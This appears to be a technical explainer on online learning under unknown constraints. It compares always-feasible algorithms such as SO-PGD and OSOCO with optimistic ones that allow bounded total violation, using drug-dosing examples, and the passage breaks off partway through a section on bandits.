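# Staying feasible in every round or allowing bounded total violation: what each costs in regret when constraints are unknown

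## What are the two guarantees, and how is each measured?

In online learning with unknown constraints, a learner makes a long series of decisions, each subject to a limit that it doesn't know and can only measure with error. Doctors testing doses of a new drug face this problem, as do engineers programming a robot to carry an unknown weight. The best decisions are often close to the limit, so a learner that stays well away from it performs worse, but one that searches for it may cross it.

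An *always-feasible* algorithm satisfies the constraint with every action it takes. The weaker guarantee lets some actions break the constraint, as long as the *total violation*, the sum of the amounts by which they exceed it, grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, typically like √T. The average violation per round then shrinks towards zero. Each guarantee is paired with a bound on *regret*, the performance lost while learning.

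Zinkevich introduced the basic framework, online convex optimisation, in a 2003 paper that assumes the learner knows the constraints. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang began the study of cumulative violation in 2012. Work on strict feasibility under an unknown linear constraint grew quickly from around 2019 in a related field, linear bandits, where the learner sees only a noisy reward for the action it took.

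### The protocol and the regret

A clean version of the problem comes from Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*. Each of the T rounds has three steps:

1. The learner picks an action x_t, a vector of d numbers, from a known convex set. At the same time an adversary, who may react to earlier actions, picks a convex loss function f_t.
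2. The learner incurs the loss f_t(x_t) and then sees the whole function f_t.
3. The learner sees a noisy constraint value, y_t = Ax_t + ε_t, at the chosen action only.

The learner knows the vector of limits b but not the matrix A, which stays fixed. An action x is feasible when Ax ≤ b holds in every row. The noise has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

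*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) uses drug dosing as an example. The action is a combination of d drugs, and each constraint caps the drop in a measure such as a liver-function score. In the simplest case, there is one drug, given at a dose x between 0 and 10 mg. Suppose the mean side-effect score is ax, the true slope a is 2 points per mg, and the limit is 12 points. Doses up to 6 mg are then feasible, but the learner knows only the limit, not the slope. Each patient's score also varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1 point. A dose of zero is feasible whatever the slope, so it can serve as the *safe starting action* that an always-feasible algorithm needs.

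Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of a benchmark:

R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(x*),

where x* is the best single feasible action in hindsight. If the benefit of the drug is one unit per mg, x* is 6 mg for every patient. Giving 5 mg to 100 patients produces a regret of 100. Giving 7 mg to 100 patients produces a regret of −100, because the benchmark has to respect the limit and the learner did not. A low regret figure therefore means little until one knows the violation that came with it. Chen and colleagues close this loophole by summing only the positive part of each round's shortfall, so that an unsafe but effective dose earns no credit.

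### Four ways to score a constraint

In round t, v_t is the constraint value minus the limit, here 2x_t − 12. Feasibility in every round means v_t ≤ 0 for all t. If some rounds break the limit, there are several ways to add up the violations, and *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) compares three. *Total violation* is the sum of the positive parts of v_t. *Net violation* is the positive part of the sum of v_t, so a round under the limit offsets a round over it. *Budget violation* is the largest sum of v_t over any interval of consecutive rounds, or zero if every such sum is negative.

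They come apart on quite simple sequences (T even):

| Measure | −1, +1, −1, +1, … | T/2 rounds of −1, then T/2 of +1 | 1/√T in every round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net violation | 0 | 0 | √T |
| Budget violation | 1 | T/2 | √T |
| Total violation | T/2 | T/2 | √T |

Net violation never exceeds budget violation, which never exceeds total violation, and all three are equal when no round has any slack. The middle column shows that under budget violation, an early surplus cannot offset a later overspend, since the interval can start after the surplus. Aggarwal also interprets budget violation as the capacity a battery needs if it starts full, drains with every overspend and recharges with every underspend.

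A signed sum suits an energy budget but not patients, because giving one patient too little does not offset giving another too much. Chen and colleagues likewise object that signed sums let a learner alternate between very safe but useless actions and effective but dangerous ones. Of the three measures, total violation is the relevant one for dosing, and it is the one the second guarantee bounds.

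Terminology varies between papers, so only the formula reliably identifies which violation is measured. CCV (cumulative constraint violation) means net violation in Aggarwal's paper and total violation in several others. Chen and colleagues' "net safety violation" is a sum of positive parts, so it is total violation in the terms used here. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, call the same sum "hard constraint violation", although an algorithm that merely bounds it provides what most authors call a soft guarantee.

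Total violation doesn't show how the excess is spread across rounds. A total of √T can mean √T rounds that each exceed the limit by 1, or T rounds that each exceed it by 1/√T. With a million patients, the first is a thousand people each one point over the limit, and the second is everyone over by a thousandth of a point. Few doctors would consider these equivalent. Chen and colleagues distinguish them by counting only the excess beyond a tolerance ε. With ε = 0.01, the first pattern scores 990 and the second scores zero. A plain √T bound is consistent with either pattern, so predicting which will occur requires looking at how the algorithm behaves.

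### What the constraint binds, and what "always" means

In nearly all of this work, the constraint applies to the mean side-effect score, not to individual scores. Chen and colleagues call such limits "pseudo-constraints" for that reason. At 6 mg the mean score is exactly 12, and with symmetric noise half the patients score above 12. Lee (2026) draws this distinction for cancer trials in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*. These trials target a probability, and the maximum tolerated dose is the highest dose at which the chance of a score at or above the threshold stays acceptable. The conventional acceptable chance is around 0.3, according to *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*.

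If the spread of the scores is known and the same at every dose, a probability target is equivalent to a mean constraint with a tighter limit. In the running example, a 30% chance of exceeding 12 points requires a mean of about 11.5, which corresponds to a dose of about 5.7 mg. The conversion is harder when the spread grows with the dose. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) treats that case, requiring each patient's observed score to stay under the limit with probability 1−δ. It uses a separate δ′ for the chance that the learner has misjudged the constraint. A per-patient δ of 0.05 still allows about one patient in twenty to exceed the limit.

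Some papers also loosen the constraint by applying it to an average over actions. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), the learner picks a lottery over actions, and only the lottery's average cost has to meet the limit. Suppose the drug comes in 2 mg and 10 mg tablets and each patient takes one. A coin flip between them averages 6 mg and a score of 12, so it counts as feasible, even though half the patients receive 10 mg, which has a mean score of 20. "Feasible in every round" is therefore a much weaker guarantee in these papers than it sounds. The benchmark changes too. The best feasible tablet is the 2 mg one, but the best feasible lottery averages 6 mg, which is why *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) measures regret against the best lottery.

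"Always" means that, with probability at least 1−δ, all T actions satisfy the true constraint. With δ = 0.05, a run has up to a 5% chance of including a violation, and the guarantee doesn't limit how bad such a run could be. In all other runs, every round is safe. Hutchinson and colleagues also prove an alternative guarantee, in which the constraint holds in every round on average over the randomness. They do this by tightening the limit very slightly and choosing δ of order 1/T, so that the rare bad runs cannot push the average over the limit.

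### Confidence widths, and the two sets they produce

Every algorithm that estimates the constraint has to turn noisy scores into a statement about which doses could be feasible. The usual tool is least squares: find the slope â that best fits the scores so far, with a small penalty λ that keeps the estimate stable. The error in the predicted score at dose x is then at most the *confidence width*,

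width(x) = β · x / √V, where V = λ + Σ x_s²,

and the sum runs over the doses given so far. With d drugs, V becomes the matrix λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ and the width becomes β√(xᵀV⁻¹x). The width is small in directions that the learner has tried often. A hundred patients on drug A say a lot about drug A and nothing about drug B, so a cocktail heavy in B keeps a large width.

The multiplier β sets how cautious the statement is. Pacchiano and colleagues take theirs from a 2011 theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári:

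β = R√(d · log((1 + (t−1)L²/λ)/δ)) + √λ · S,

where R is the scale of the noise, L the largest possible size of an action and S a known bound on the size of the unknown parameter. With this β the bound holds in all rounds at once with probability at least 1−δ. Extra certainty is fairly cheap, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. For the 26th patient in the dosing example, with λ = 1, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.00005 raises the first term of β from 3.3 to 4.2.

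The width is even simpler for a short list of separate actions. Genalti and colleagues use √(4 ln(TKm/δ)/N) for an action tried N times, with K actions and m constraints. For a million rounds, ten actions, one constraint and δ = 0.05, the width after 100 tries is still 0.87 on a cost scale from 0 to 1.

The width defines two sets of actions. The *optimistic set* contains every action that might be feasible given the data, meaning its estimated value minus the width is within the limit. The *pessimistic set* contains every action that is certainly feasible, meaning its estimated value plus the width is within the limit. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) define both sets for constraints of any shape. They keep all the constraint functions that fit the data. An action is in the optimistic set if it satisfies at least one of these constraints, and in the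 pessimistic set if it satisfies all of them. With high probability, the true feasible set contains the pessimistic set and is contained in the optimistic set.

The dosing example uses λ = 1 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, β = 3. With δ = 0.05, the formula would give a β of at least 5.3, and the two sets would lie further apart. Suppose 25 patients have taken 2 mg each. Then V = 1 + 25 × 4 = 101, and the width is about 0.3 points per mg. If the estimated slope is 2.1, the true slope should lie between 1.8 and 2.4.

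- The optimistic set runs from 0 to 12/1.8, about 6.7 mg.
- The pessimistic set runs from 0 to 12/2.4, or 5 mg.
- The true feasible set, which the learner cannot see, runs from 0 to 6 mg.

A learner that gives the highest pessimistic dose forgoes 1 mg of benefit per patient, while one that gives the highest optimistic dose overshoots the limit by about 1.3 points. After another 100 patients receive 5 mg, V rises to 2,601 and the width falls to 0.06 points per mg. With an estimate of 2.02, the highest optimistic dose is now 6.1 mg and the highest pessimistic dose is 5.8 mg, so both the forgone benefit and the overshoot are smaller.

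An *optimistic algorithm* chooses actions from the outer set and accepts the resulting constraint violations, while an always-feasible algorithm chooses only from the inner set. Some papers label the sets differently. Genalti and colleagues use "safe decision space" for an optimistic set, which may include actions that violate the constraint.

### What the rates amount to

The example also suggests where √T comes from. If patients keep receiving doses of ordinary size, V grows in proportion to the number of patients t, so the width shrinks like 1/√t. Adding up 1/√t over T rounds gives roughly 2√T.

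Three regret rates recur in the literature. Early always-feasible algorithms had regret of order T^(2/3). The standard rate for either guarantee under a fixed linear constraint is now √T, and some optimistic algorithms have regret of order log²T on favourable problems. At T = 1,000,000, these rates come to 10,000, 1,000 and about 191. Average regret per round falls to 0.01 after a million rounds at the T^(2/3) rate, but after only ten thousand at the √T rate.

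These figures leave out the constants, which can be enormous. The regret bound of Hutchinson and colleagues has a first term, for the cost of staying feasible, equal to

4(DG/b_min) · β_T · √(3dT log T),

where D is the diameter of the action set, G the steepest slope of any loss, β_T the final value of their multiplier and b_min the smallest limit. Since their safe starting action is zero, b_min is also the slack with which that action satisfies the constraint, known as the *starting margin* s. Take an easy-looking case: one dimension, one constraint, D = 2, G = 1, b_min = ½, noise scale and parameter bound both 1, and δ = 0.05. At a million rounds the term is about 630,000. The worst regret possible in that problem is 2,000,000. Proven bounds are usually loose, and the algorithm should do far better in practice, but "√T regret" plainly does not promise a regret of 1,000.

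The faster rate also has a hidden factor of 1/Δ. For linear bandits with known constraints, Chen and colleagues give the rate as log²T/Δ, where Δ is the gap in reward between the best corner of the feasible set and the next best. At T = 10⁶, log²T is about 191, so with Δ = 0.1 the rate is about 1,900, which is more than √T = 1,000.

Short runs can reverse the ranking. Ignoring constants, log²T drops below √T only after about 5,500 rounds. Lee puts the usual size of a phase I cancer trial at 30 to 50 patients. At 45 patients, log²T is 14.5, T^(2/3) is 12.7 and √T is 6.7.

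## How can an algorithm stay feasible in every round, and what regret does it reach?

An always-feasible algorithm may play only from the pessimistic set. That set starts small and can grow only through data from actions inside it. Early algorithms spent a block of rounds learning the constraint before they began optimising, which led to regret of order T^(2/3). Later ones learn the constraint while they optimise, and reach regret of order √T with no violation.

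### Exploring first

In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) designed one of the earliest of these algorithms, Safe-LUCB, for linear bandits. The mean loss of an action x is μ·x, where μ is an unknown vector, and the constraint is μ·Bx ≤ c, with B and c known. The learner never measures the constraint value, but because μ determines both the loss and the constraint, every noisy loss is also evidence about the constraint.

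Safe-LUCB starts with actions so small that they are feasible whatever μ is. In the dosing example, a doctor who knows only that the slope is at most 6 points per mg can safely give up to 2 mg. The algorithm draws random actions from this small set for T′ rounds. It then recomputes the pessimistic set every round and plays the action in that set with the lowest plausible loss.

The regret depends on the slack at the best feasible action x*. The learner can certify that x* is feasible only if twice the confidence width at x* is no larger than that slack. Widths shrink like 1/√T′, so the exploration needed grows like 1/slack². If the drug comes only in doses up to 5 mg, the best dose is 5 mg, with a mean score of 10 and a slack of 2 points. With β = 3, testing 2 mg on 56 patients is enough to certify it. If the maximum dose is 5.9 mg, the slack is only 0.2 points and certification takes about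 7,800 patients.

Amani and colleagues prove regret of order √T, up to a logarithm, if the slack is positive and the learner knows its size. With a linear loss and a convex action set, a best feasible action that has slack would also be best without the constraint, so this result covers only cases where the constraint doesn't affect the best action. When the constraint does matter, as in the original dosing example where the best dose of 6 mg is exactly at the limit, the slack is zero and the proven rate is T^(2/3). The same rate applies when the learner doesn't know the slack. A variant that estimates the slack during exploration did better in simulations, but it has no better proven rate.

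Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, extended the approach to adversarial losses. In that setting the best action depends on losses that haven't arrived yet, so it makes little sense to assume a known slack there. Their algorithm, SO-PGD (safe online projected gradient descent), has three steps:

1. For T₀ rounds, play a mixture of the safe starting action and a fresh random vector. The weight on the random part is proportional to the starting margin s, and small enough that it can never use up the margin.
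2. Estimate the constraint matrix by least squares and compute the pessimistic set once.
3. For the remaining rounds, run gradient descent inside that set. After each loss, take a step downhill and then move to the nearest point of the set, which is known as projecting onto it.

The random part is essential because repeating the safe starting action would only show how that one action scores. For example, the algorithm cannot estimate the slope from doses of zero alone.

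### Where T^(2/3) comes from

The regret of SO-PGD has three parts. Each exploratory round adds at most a constant, so exploration contributes on the order of T₀. Gradient descent adds a term of order √T, the smallest of the three. The third part arises because the pessimistic set is too small. After T₀ exploratory rounds, the estimation error and the distance from the best feasible action to this set are both about 1/√T₀. That distance adds to the regret in nearly all T rounds, for a total of about T/√T₀.

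Ignoring constants, the best T₀ therefore minimises

T₀ + T/√T₀.

The derivative, 1 − T/(2T₀^(3/2)), is zero at T₀ = (T/2)^(2/3), or about 0.63·T^(2/3). Both terms are then of order T^(2/3), and no other choice of T₀ gives a lower order. Chaudhary and Kalathil set T₀ = T^(2/3).

The dosing example shows the same trade-off. Suppose a million patients arrive, and the first T₀ receive 2 mg, which forgoes 4 mg of benefit each. Everyone else receives the highest dose that the pessimistic estimate allows after those first T₀ patients. For simplicity, β is 3 and the estimated slope equals the true slope.

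| Exploratory patients | Forgone while exploring (mg) | Forgone afterwards (mg) | Total (mg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 139,000 | 143,000 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 44,000 | 84,000 |
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 13,000 | 413,000 |

The bound for SO-PGD also holds only for long runs. The minimum T grows like 1/s⁶, so halving the starting margin s multiplies the minimum T by 64.

Chaudhary and Kalathil simulated the algorithm in two dimensions with T = 1,000,000 and T₀ = 10,000. In the runs they plotted, every action stayed feasible, although the region given by the plain least-squares estimate, with no allowance for error, extended past the true limits in places. Regret divided by t^(2/3) settled at about 20 for linear losses and about 4 for quadratic ones, so final regret was roughly 200,000 and 40,000. They read this as confirming the rate, but it is weak evidence because all the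 runs used the same T and T₀, while the theorem describes how regret changes as T and T₀ grow together.

Both papers left open whether an always-feasible algorithm could do better without extra assumptions. The dosing example suggests that it could. SO-PGD computes its pessimistic set once and never uses the 990,000 later scores. A doctor who re-estimates the slope after every patient and always gives the highest dose in the updated pessimistic set forgoes about 1.5/√t mg on patient t. Over a million patients, that adds up to about 3,000 mg, compared with 84,000 mg in the best row of the table.

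With more than one drug, this simple rule can get stuck on a suboptimal treatment. Suppose drug A works as before, with a benefit of 1 unit per mg and a slope of 2 points per mg, which the doctor now knows almost exactly. Drug B, available up to 2 mg, has no benefit of its own but lowers the side-effect score by 1 point per mg. The best treatment is 7 mg of A with 2 mg of B, for a mean score of 14 − 2 = 12. But nobody has received B yet, so the doctor knows only that its slope is between −3 and +3 (the range that λ = 1 and β = 3 give for an untested drug). The pessimistic set contains only treatments that would stay within the limit even if B's slope were +3, and the best of these is 6 mg of A and no B. That treatment produces no data on B, so the doctor gives it to every later patient too, with a regret of 1 unit per patient.

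Exploring first avoids this problem by testing every direction, including many that turn out not to matter. To reach √T regret, an algorithm has to test B without using T^(2/3) rounds to test everything else.

### Choose optimistically, then shrink

The 2024 paper by Hutchinson and colleagues solves this problem with the algorithm OSOCO (Optimistically Safe Online Convex Optimisation). The optimistic set determines which direction to try, and the pessimistic set determines how far to go in that direction. The safe starting action is assumed to be at the origin. If it is elsewhere and the learner knows its constraint value, shifting the coordinates moves it to the origin.

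OSOCO runs in phases. At the start of each phase, it estimates the constraint from all the data so far, computes the two sets and starts a standard online learning algorithm on the optimistic set. Each round of the phase then goes as follows:

1. The online learning algorithm proposes an action x̃_t from the optimistic set. The proposal may be infeasible.
2. OSOCO finds the largest factor γ_t between 0 and 1 for which γ_t·x̃_t lies in the pessimistic set.
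3. It plays x_t = γ_t·x̃_t, and observes the loss function and the noisy constraint values.
4. It passes the loss function back to the online learning algorithm, which can then work out how its own proposal would have done.

The phase ends when the determinant of the data matrix V has doubled, a sign that substantial new information has come in. There are at most 4d·log T phases. In the one-drug example, V rises from 1 to about 36 million over a million patients, so it can double at most 25 times.

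For drugs A and B, the optimistic set is calculated as if B lowers the score by 3 points per mg. The most attractive combination in that set is 9 mg of A with 2 mg of B, which would score 18 − 6 = 12, exactly the limit. In the worst case, B raises the score by 3 points per mg, and the same combination would score 18 + 6 = 24, twice the limit. OSOCO therefore halves both doses and gives 4.5 mg of A with 1 mg of B. This patient benefits less than from 6 mg of A alone, but the resulting score provides information about B.

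After about 35 patients have received at least 1 mg of B, the plausible slopes for B narrow to roughly −1.5 to −0.5. The best proposal is then 7.5 mg of A with 2 mg of B, and OSOCO shrinks it by only a seventh, to 6.4 mg of A with 1.7 mg of B. This dose is already better than 6 mg of A alone, and later doses keep moving towards the true optimum.

### The shrinkage inequality

The regret proof depends on a bound on how much OSOCO shrinks each proposal:

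1 − γ_t ≤ 2·width(x_t)/s.

In the paper's notation the right-hand side is 2β‖x_t‖/b_min, where ‖x_t‖ = √(x_tᵀV⁻¹x_t) and b_min, the smallest limit, equals s.

The derivation is short for a single constraint with limit b = s. In it, w is the width at the proposal x̃, and â·x̃ is the estimated constraint value there.

- Since x̃ is in the optimistic set, â·x̃ − w ≤ s. Adding 2w to both sides gives â·x̃ + w ≤ s + 2w.
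- Multiplying an action by a factor multiplies both its estimated value and its width by that factor. Scaling x̃ by s/(s + 2w) therefore brings its pessimistic value down to at most s, which puts it in the pessimistic set.
- OSOCO uses the largest factor that works, so γ ≥ s/(s + 2w).
- Rearranging gives 1 − γ ≤ 2γw/s. And γw is the width at γx̃, the action that OSOCO actually plays.

With several constraints, the one with the smallest limit determines the bound. In the two-drug example, the played cocktail contains 1 mg of B and has a width of 3 points, so the bound is 2 × 3/12 = 0.5. This matches what OSOCO did, which was to shrink the proposal by exactly half.

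The last step of the derivation matters most because it gives a bound in terms of the played action's width. A bound in terms of the proposal's width would be of little use, since the learner never tries the proposal and its width might stay large forever. When OSOCO has to shrink a proposal a lot, the round adds more regret, but the played action must also have a large width, so measuring it reduces the uncertainty.

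### Why not project instead?

SO-PGD makes an infeasible point feasible by moving it to the nearest point in the pessimistic set. This usually changes the action less than shrinking does, so it seems to add less regret. Hutchinson and colleagues shrink the proposed action instead because shrinking keeps its direction, so the measurement gives information about the direction that looked promising.

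Projection can lose that direction completely. In the two-drug example, the proposal was 9 mg of A with 2 mg of B. The nearest point in the pessimistic set is 6 mg of A with no B, which is where the simple rule got stuck. The width there is close to zero even though projection has moved the action a long way, so no bound like the shrinkage inequality can hold. The optimistic algorithm would propose B every time, only for projection to remove it. SO-PGD can use projection because its exploratory rounds have already tested every direction.

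### From one round to d√T

Hutchinson and colleagues split the regret into the optimistic regret, which the learner would have if it played the proposals, and the cost of safety, which is the extra loss from playing the shrunken actions instead.

The shrinkage inequality takes care of the cost of safety. If losses have slope at most G and the action set has diameter D, shrinking costs at most GD(1 − γ_t) in round t, and hence at most (2GD/s)·width(x_t). It remains to add up the widths. Within a phase V at most doubles its determinant, so the width from the start of the phase is at most twice the up-to-date one. For the up-to-date widths, a standard result called the elliptic potential lemma gives

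Σ x_tᵀV_t⁻¹x_t ≤ 2d·log(1 + T/(λd)).

With one drug, each term is x_t²/V_t, the proportion by which patient t increases V. These proportions sum to roughly the logarithm of V's total growth, about 17 after a million patients. The widths are β times the square roots of these terms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of T square roots is at most √T times the square root of the sum, so the widths add up to at most about β√(dT log T). Since β contains a factor of √d, safety adds about d√T/s to the regret, ignoring logarithms.

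OSOCO avoids the exploration phase because its errors need to be small only in the directions it keeps playing, whereas SO-PGD needs small errors in every direction before it starts optimising.

The optimistic regret is easier to bound. With high probability, the optimistic set contains every feasible action, including the best one, x*, so the online learning algorithm's regret bound holds against x*. Restarting the algorithm at each phase multiplies that bound by about √(d log T). With a suitable algorithm, the optimistic regret is also of order d√T.

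OSOCO has regret of about d√T and never violates the constraints, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ bounds the chance that the confidence sets fail, and the other bounds the chance of unlucky random draws by the online learning algorithm. Unlucky draws can increase the regret but can't cause a violation, so every round is feasible with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Computation and simulations

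The optimistic set is usually not convex, so OSOCO needs a method other than gradient descent, which requires a convex set. Two actions can each be in the optimistic set because they satisfy different plausible constraints, even though no plausible constraint allows the point halfway between them. The pessimistic set is convex because its actions satisfy every plausible constraint.

One option is to cover the set with a fine grid and run Hedge, a standard method that shifts weight towards grid points with low losses. This achieves the d√T rate but needs a very large grid. For a million rounds with D = 2 and G = 1, the paper's formula allows for about 32 million points in two dimensions and more than 10¹⁹ in five.

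Hutchinson and colleagues therefore also give an efficient version. It slightly enlarges the optimistic set to make it a union of 2d convex pieces, runs a separate copy of gradient descent on each piece, and uses Hedge to choose which copy's proposal to use. Each round takes only 2d projections, but the regret bound rises to d^(3/2)√T, about three times as large in ten dimensions.

They tested the efficient version on a two-dimensional problem. The loss in each round is 3‖x − v_t‖², where v_t is a random point with both coordinates between −1 and 0. Actions lie in the unit disc, the constraint is −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.8, and the measurement noise has a scale of 0.01. Over 30 trials, they compared OSOCO with SO-PGD and with drift-plus-penalty, a 2017 algorithm by Yu, Neely and Wei that permits violations and penalises them more heavily as they accumulate.

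Drift-plus-penalty had the lowest regret but violated the constraint substantially. OSOCO had the next lowest regret, below SO-PGD's, and never violated the fixed constraint. When the experimenters tuned drift-plus-penalty to keep its violation very small, its regret became large.

Part of drift-plus-penalty's advantage comes from violating the constraint, which regret doesn't penalize. If v_t is uniformly distributed, the best action without the constraint is (−0.5, −0.5), which exceeds the limit by 0.2. The best feasible action is (−0.4, −0.4), and its average loss is higher by 0.06 per round. An algorithm that ignored the constraint could therefore have a regret of about −600 after 10,000 rounds. The comparison with SO-PGD is fairer because both algorithms stay feasible, but it uses only one easy problem with two dimensions, one constraint and very little noise.

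### Constraints of other shapes

At about the same time, Sridharan and Yoo reached the √T rate from a more general starting point. Their constraint can be any function from a known class. Their method has three components:

- a regression method, which predicts constraint values from the noisy feedback;
- an online learning method, which proposes a (possibly random) action from the optimistic set;
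- a mapping, which turns each proposal into an action from the pessimistic set.

The regret bound is

Regret ≤ κ · min over α of [αT + 20·R·E(α)/α] + (regret of the online learning method) + √(T log(1/δ)).

R is the total squared error of the regression method. E(α) is the eluder dimension of the class, roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action still reveals something new, at precision α, after all the earlier ones. The bracketed expression bounds the total uncertainty at the actions the learner plays, as the elliptic potential lemma does for OSOCO.

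The factor κ measures the quality of the mapping as the largest possible ratio of the loss the mapping adds to the uncertainty at the action it produces. When κ is small, the learner gives up performance only when it learns something in return. The shrinkage inequality guarantees this for linear constraints.

For a linear constraint, Sridharan and Yoo use the same shrinking step and show that κ is at most a constant divided by s. Both R and E(α) are about d, up to logarithms. Choosing α near d/√T makes both terms in the bracket about d√T, so the regret is about (d/s)√T for linear losses. With m constraints, their bound is m times larger, whereas in OSOCO's bound m appears only inside a logarithm.

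Shrinking still works if the constraint applies a fixed increasing function to a linear score, but κ is larger when the function is much steeper in some places than in others. Shrinking doesn't work for a finite list of actions, because a scaled-down action may not be on the list. For that case, Sridharan and Yoo play whichever safe action is most uncertain until only one candidate constraint remains, which amounts to exploring first again. They must also assume that playing the actions known to be safe at the start can distinguish any two candidate constraints. If those initial actions aren't informative enough, there may be no mapping that works.

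For most combinations of losses and constraints, the general theorem shows that a suitable online learning method exists but doesn't provide one. The explicit algorithm with the (d/s)√T bound is for linear losses, whereas OSOCO is an explicit algorithm for all convex losses with bounded slope.

### The forerunner in linear bandits

The shrinking idea first appeared in linear bandits. There, √T had been within reach since about 2020, through a different method. Moradipari and colleagues, Pacchiano and colleagues, and Amani and Thrampoulidis all choose directly from the pessimistic set, but exaggerate the uncertainty about the reward. Moradipari and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward vector at random and plays the action that would be best if the draw were correct. In the other two methods, the learner adds an oversized bonus for uncertainty and picks the action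 with the highest value of

estimated reward + k·width,

where k is larger than the 1 that an ordinary bandit algorithm would use.

The shrinkage inequality explains why the bonus works. The best action x* may lie outside the pessimistic set, but a shrunken copy of it lies inside. The reward lost by shrinking is at most a constant times the copy's width, so a large enough k makes up for it. The copy's estimated reward plus its bonus is then at least the true reward of x*, so the learner doesn't overlook the copy. For the standard problem, k = 1 + 2S/s is enough, where S is a known upper bound on the size of the reward vector. With S = 1 and s = 0.25, k is 9.

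Such a large multiplier causes a lot of exploration, and the learner has to fix it in advance from worst-case values. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) removes the multiplier. Its algorithm, ROFUL, picks the action with the highest plausible reward in the optimistic set, then shrinks that action until it is certainly feasible. The amount of shrinking depends on the data and falls as the estimates improve. The regret is again about (d/s)√T. In simulations with ten random directions, ROFUL did better on average than the method with the oversized bonus when the limit was between 0.25 and 1. For limits between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar and the bonus method's results varied less.

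ROFUL can find its proposal by maximising once per round because the reward vector in a bandit is fixed. OSOCO handles losses chosen by an adversary, so its proposals have to come from an online learning algorithm with its own regret guarantee, running on a set that changes and isn't convex. This is why OSOCO uses phases and Hedge.

Hutchinson and colleagues treat the bandit problem as one of choosing directions. If the best feasible reward is positive, the best action in any direction is the longest feasible one, so the learner has to find the right direction and then the right length. If every other direction is worse than the best one by at least a gap Δ, as might happen with drug cocktails in a few fixed ratios, ROFUL chooses a wrong direction in only about d²·log²T/(s²Δ²) rounds. A version that is given Δ can settle on one direction and treat the rest of the run as a one-dimensional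 problem, with a regret of about d²/(s²Δ) + √T/s.

For long runs, the dimension d thus drops out of the main term, but √T remains because the algorithm still has to find the right length. With a single drug, the direction is known, but the highest dose certain to be safe is still about 1.5/√t mg below the 6 mg limit in round t, so the total shortfall grows like √T.

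## What does an optimistic algorithm gain by permitting violation?

OSOCO takes its proposals from the optimistic set and then shrinks them until they are certainly feasible. A learner that may violate the constraint can skip the shrinking and play the proposals directly. It needs no safe starting action, its regret bound no longer has the factor 1/s, and on some problems its regret grows only like log²T. But its total violation grows like √T, and nearly every action it plays may slightly violate the constraint.

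### Playing straight from the optimistic set

The simplest result of this kind comes from Sridharan and Yoo. They take their always-feasible method, leave out the mapping into the pessimistic set, and play whatever the online learning method proposes. As before, the online learning method's own regret bound holds against the best feasible action, and here nothing is added to it. For linear losses they give a randomised form of gradient descent with regret of at most

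4GL√(T log(2/δ)),

where G is the steepest slope of any loss and L the largest size of an action. In the easy-looking case where OSOCO's bound charged about 630,000 for staying feasible, this entire bound is about 7,700.

The uncertainty about the constraint now turns up as violation, and a short argument limits it:

- The action x_t is in the optimistic set, so at least one plausible constraint allows it.
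- The true constraint is also plausible, and two plausible constraints can differ at x_t by at most twice the confidence width.
- The action therefore exceeds the true limit by at most 2·width(x_t).

Adding this up over the run gives

violation ≤ min over α of [αT + 20·R·E(α)/α],

which is the bracketed expression from their always-feasible regret bound, without the factor κ. For a linear constraint it is about d√T, up to logarithms. Sridharan and Yoo state the bound for the signed sum, or net violation. But widths are never negative, so the same proof covers total violation.

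Since the algorithm doesn't have to move anything into the pessimistic set, the bound no longer depends on the starting margin s, and the learner doesn't need to know a safe action. The algorithm still accepts a list of known safe actions, which can be empty, but uses it only to discard some constraints at the start.

In the dosing example, take λ = 1, β = 3 and doses of up to 10 mg. A doctor with no data can't rule out that the drug has no side effects, so the first patient receives the full 10 mg. That patient's mean score is 20, which is 8 points over the limit. But this one measurement cuts the width from 3 points per mg to 0.3, as much as the 25 patients on 2 mg did earlier. If the estimated slope equals the true slope, the second patient receives about 7.1 mg and has a mean score 2.1 points over the limit.

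After that, the highest optimistic dose for patient t is about 6 + 1.5/√t mg, which exceeds the limit by about 3/√t points. Over a million patients, the doctor gives about 3,000 mg more than the benchmark, with a total violation of about 6,000 points. The always-feasible doctor, who had the same uncertainty but gave the highest dose certain to be safe, fell about 3,000 mg short of the benchmark.

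Permitting violation helps more in unexplored directions. With drugs A and B, OSOCO halved its first proposal of 9 mg of A and 2 mg of B. The optimistic doctor gives the full dose, which has a mean score of 16, 4 points over the limit. Each patient who gets 2 mg of B provides four times as much information about B as one who gets 1 mg. About nine patients are enough to narrow the estimated range of B's slope to between −1.5 and −0.5, compared with up to 35 for OSOCO.

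### Optimism about the reward as well

In Sridharan and Yoo's setting, the learner sees the whole loss function after each round. Chen and colleagues study the bandit version, where the learner must also estimate the reward. Their problem is a linear programme that maximises θ·x, where θ is unknown, subject to U unknown linear constraints and some known ones that enclose a bounded region. After each action, the learner sees a noisy reward and a noisy value for each unknown constraint.

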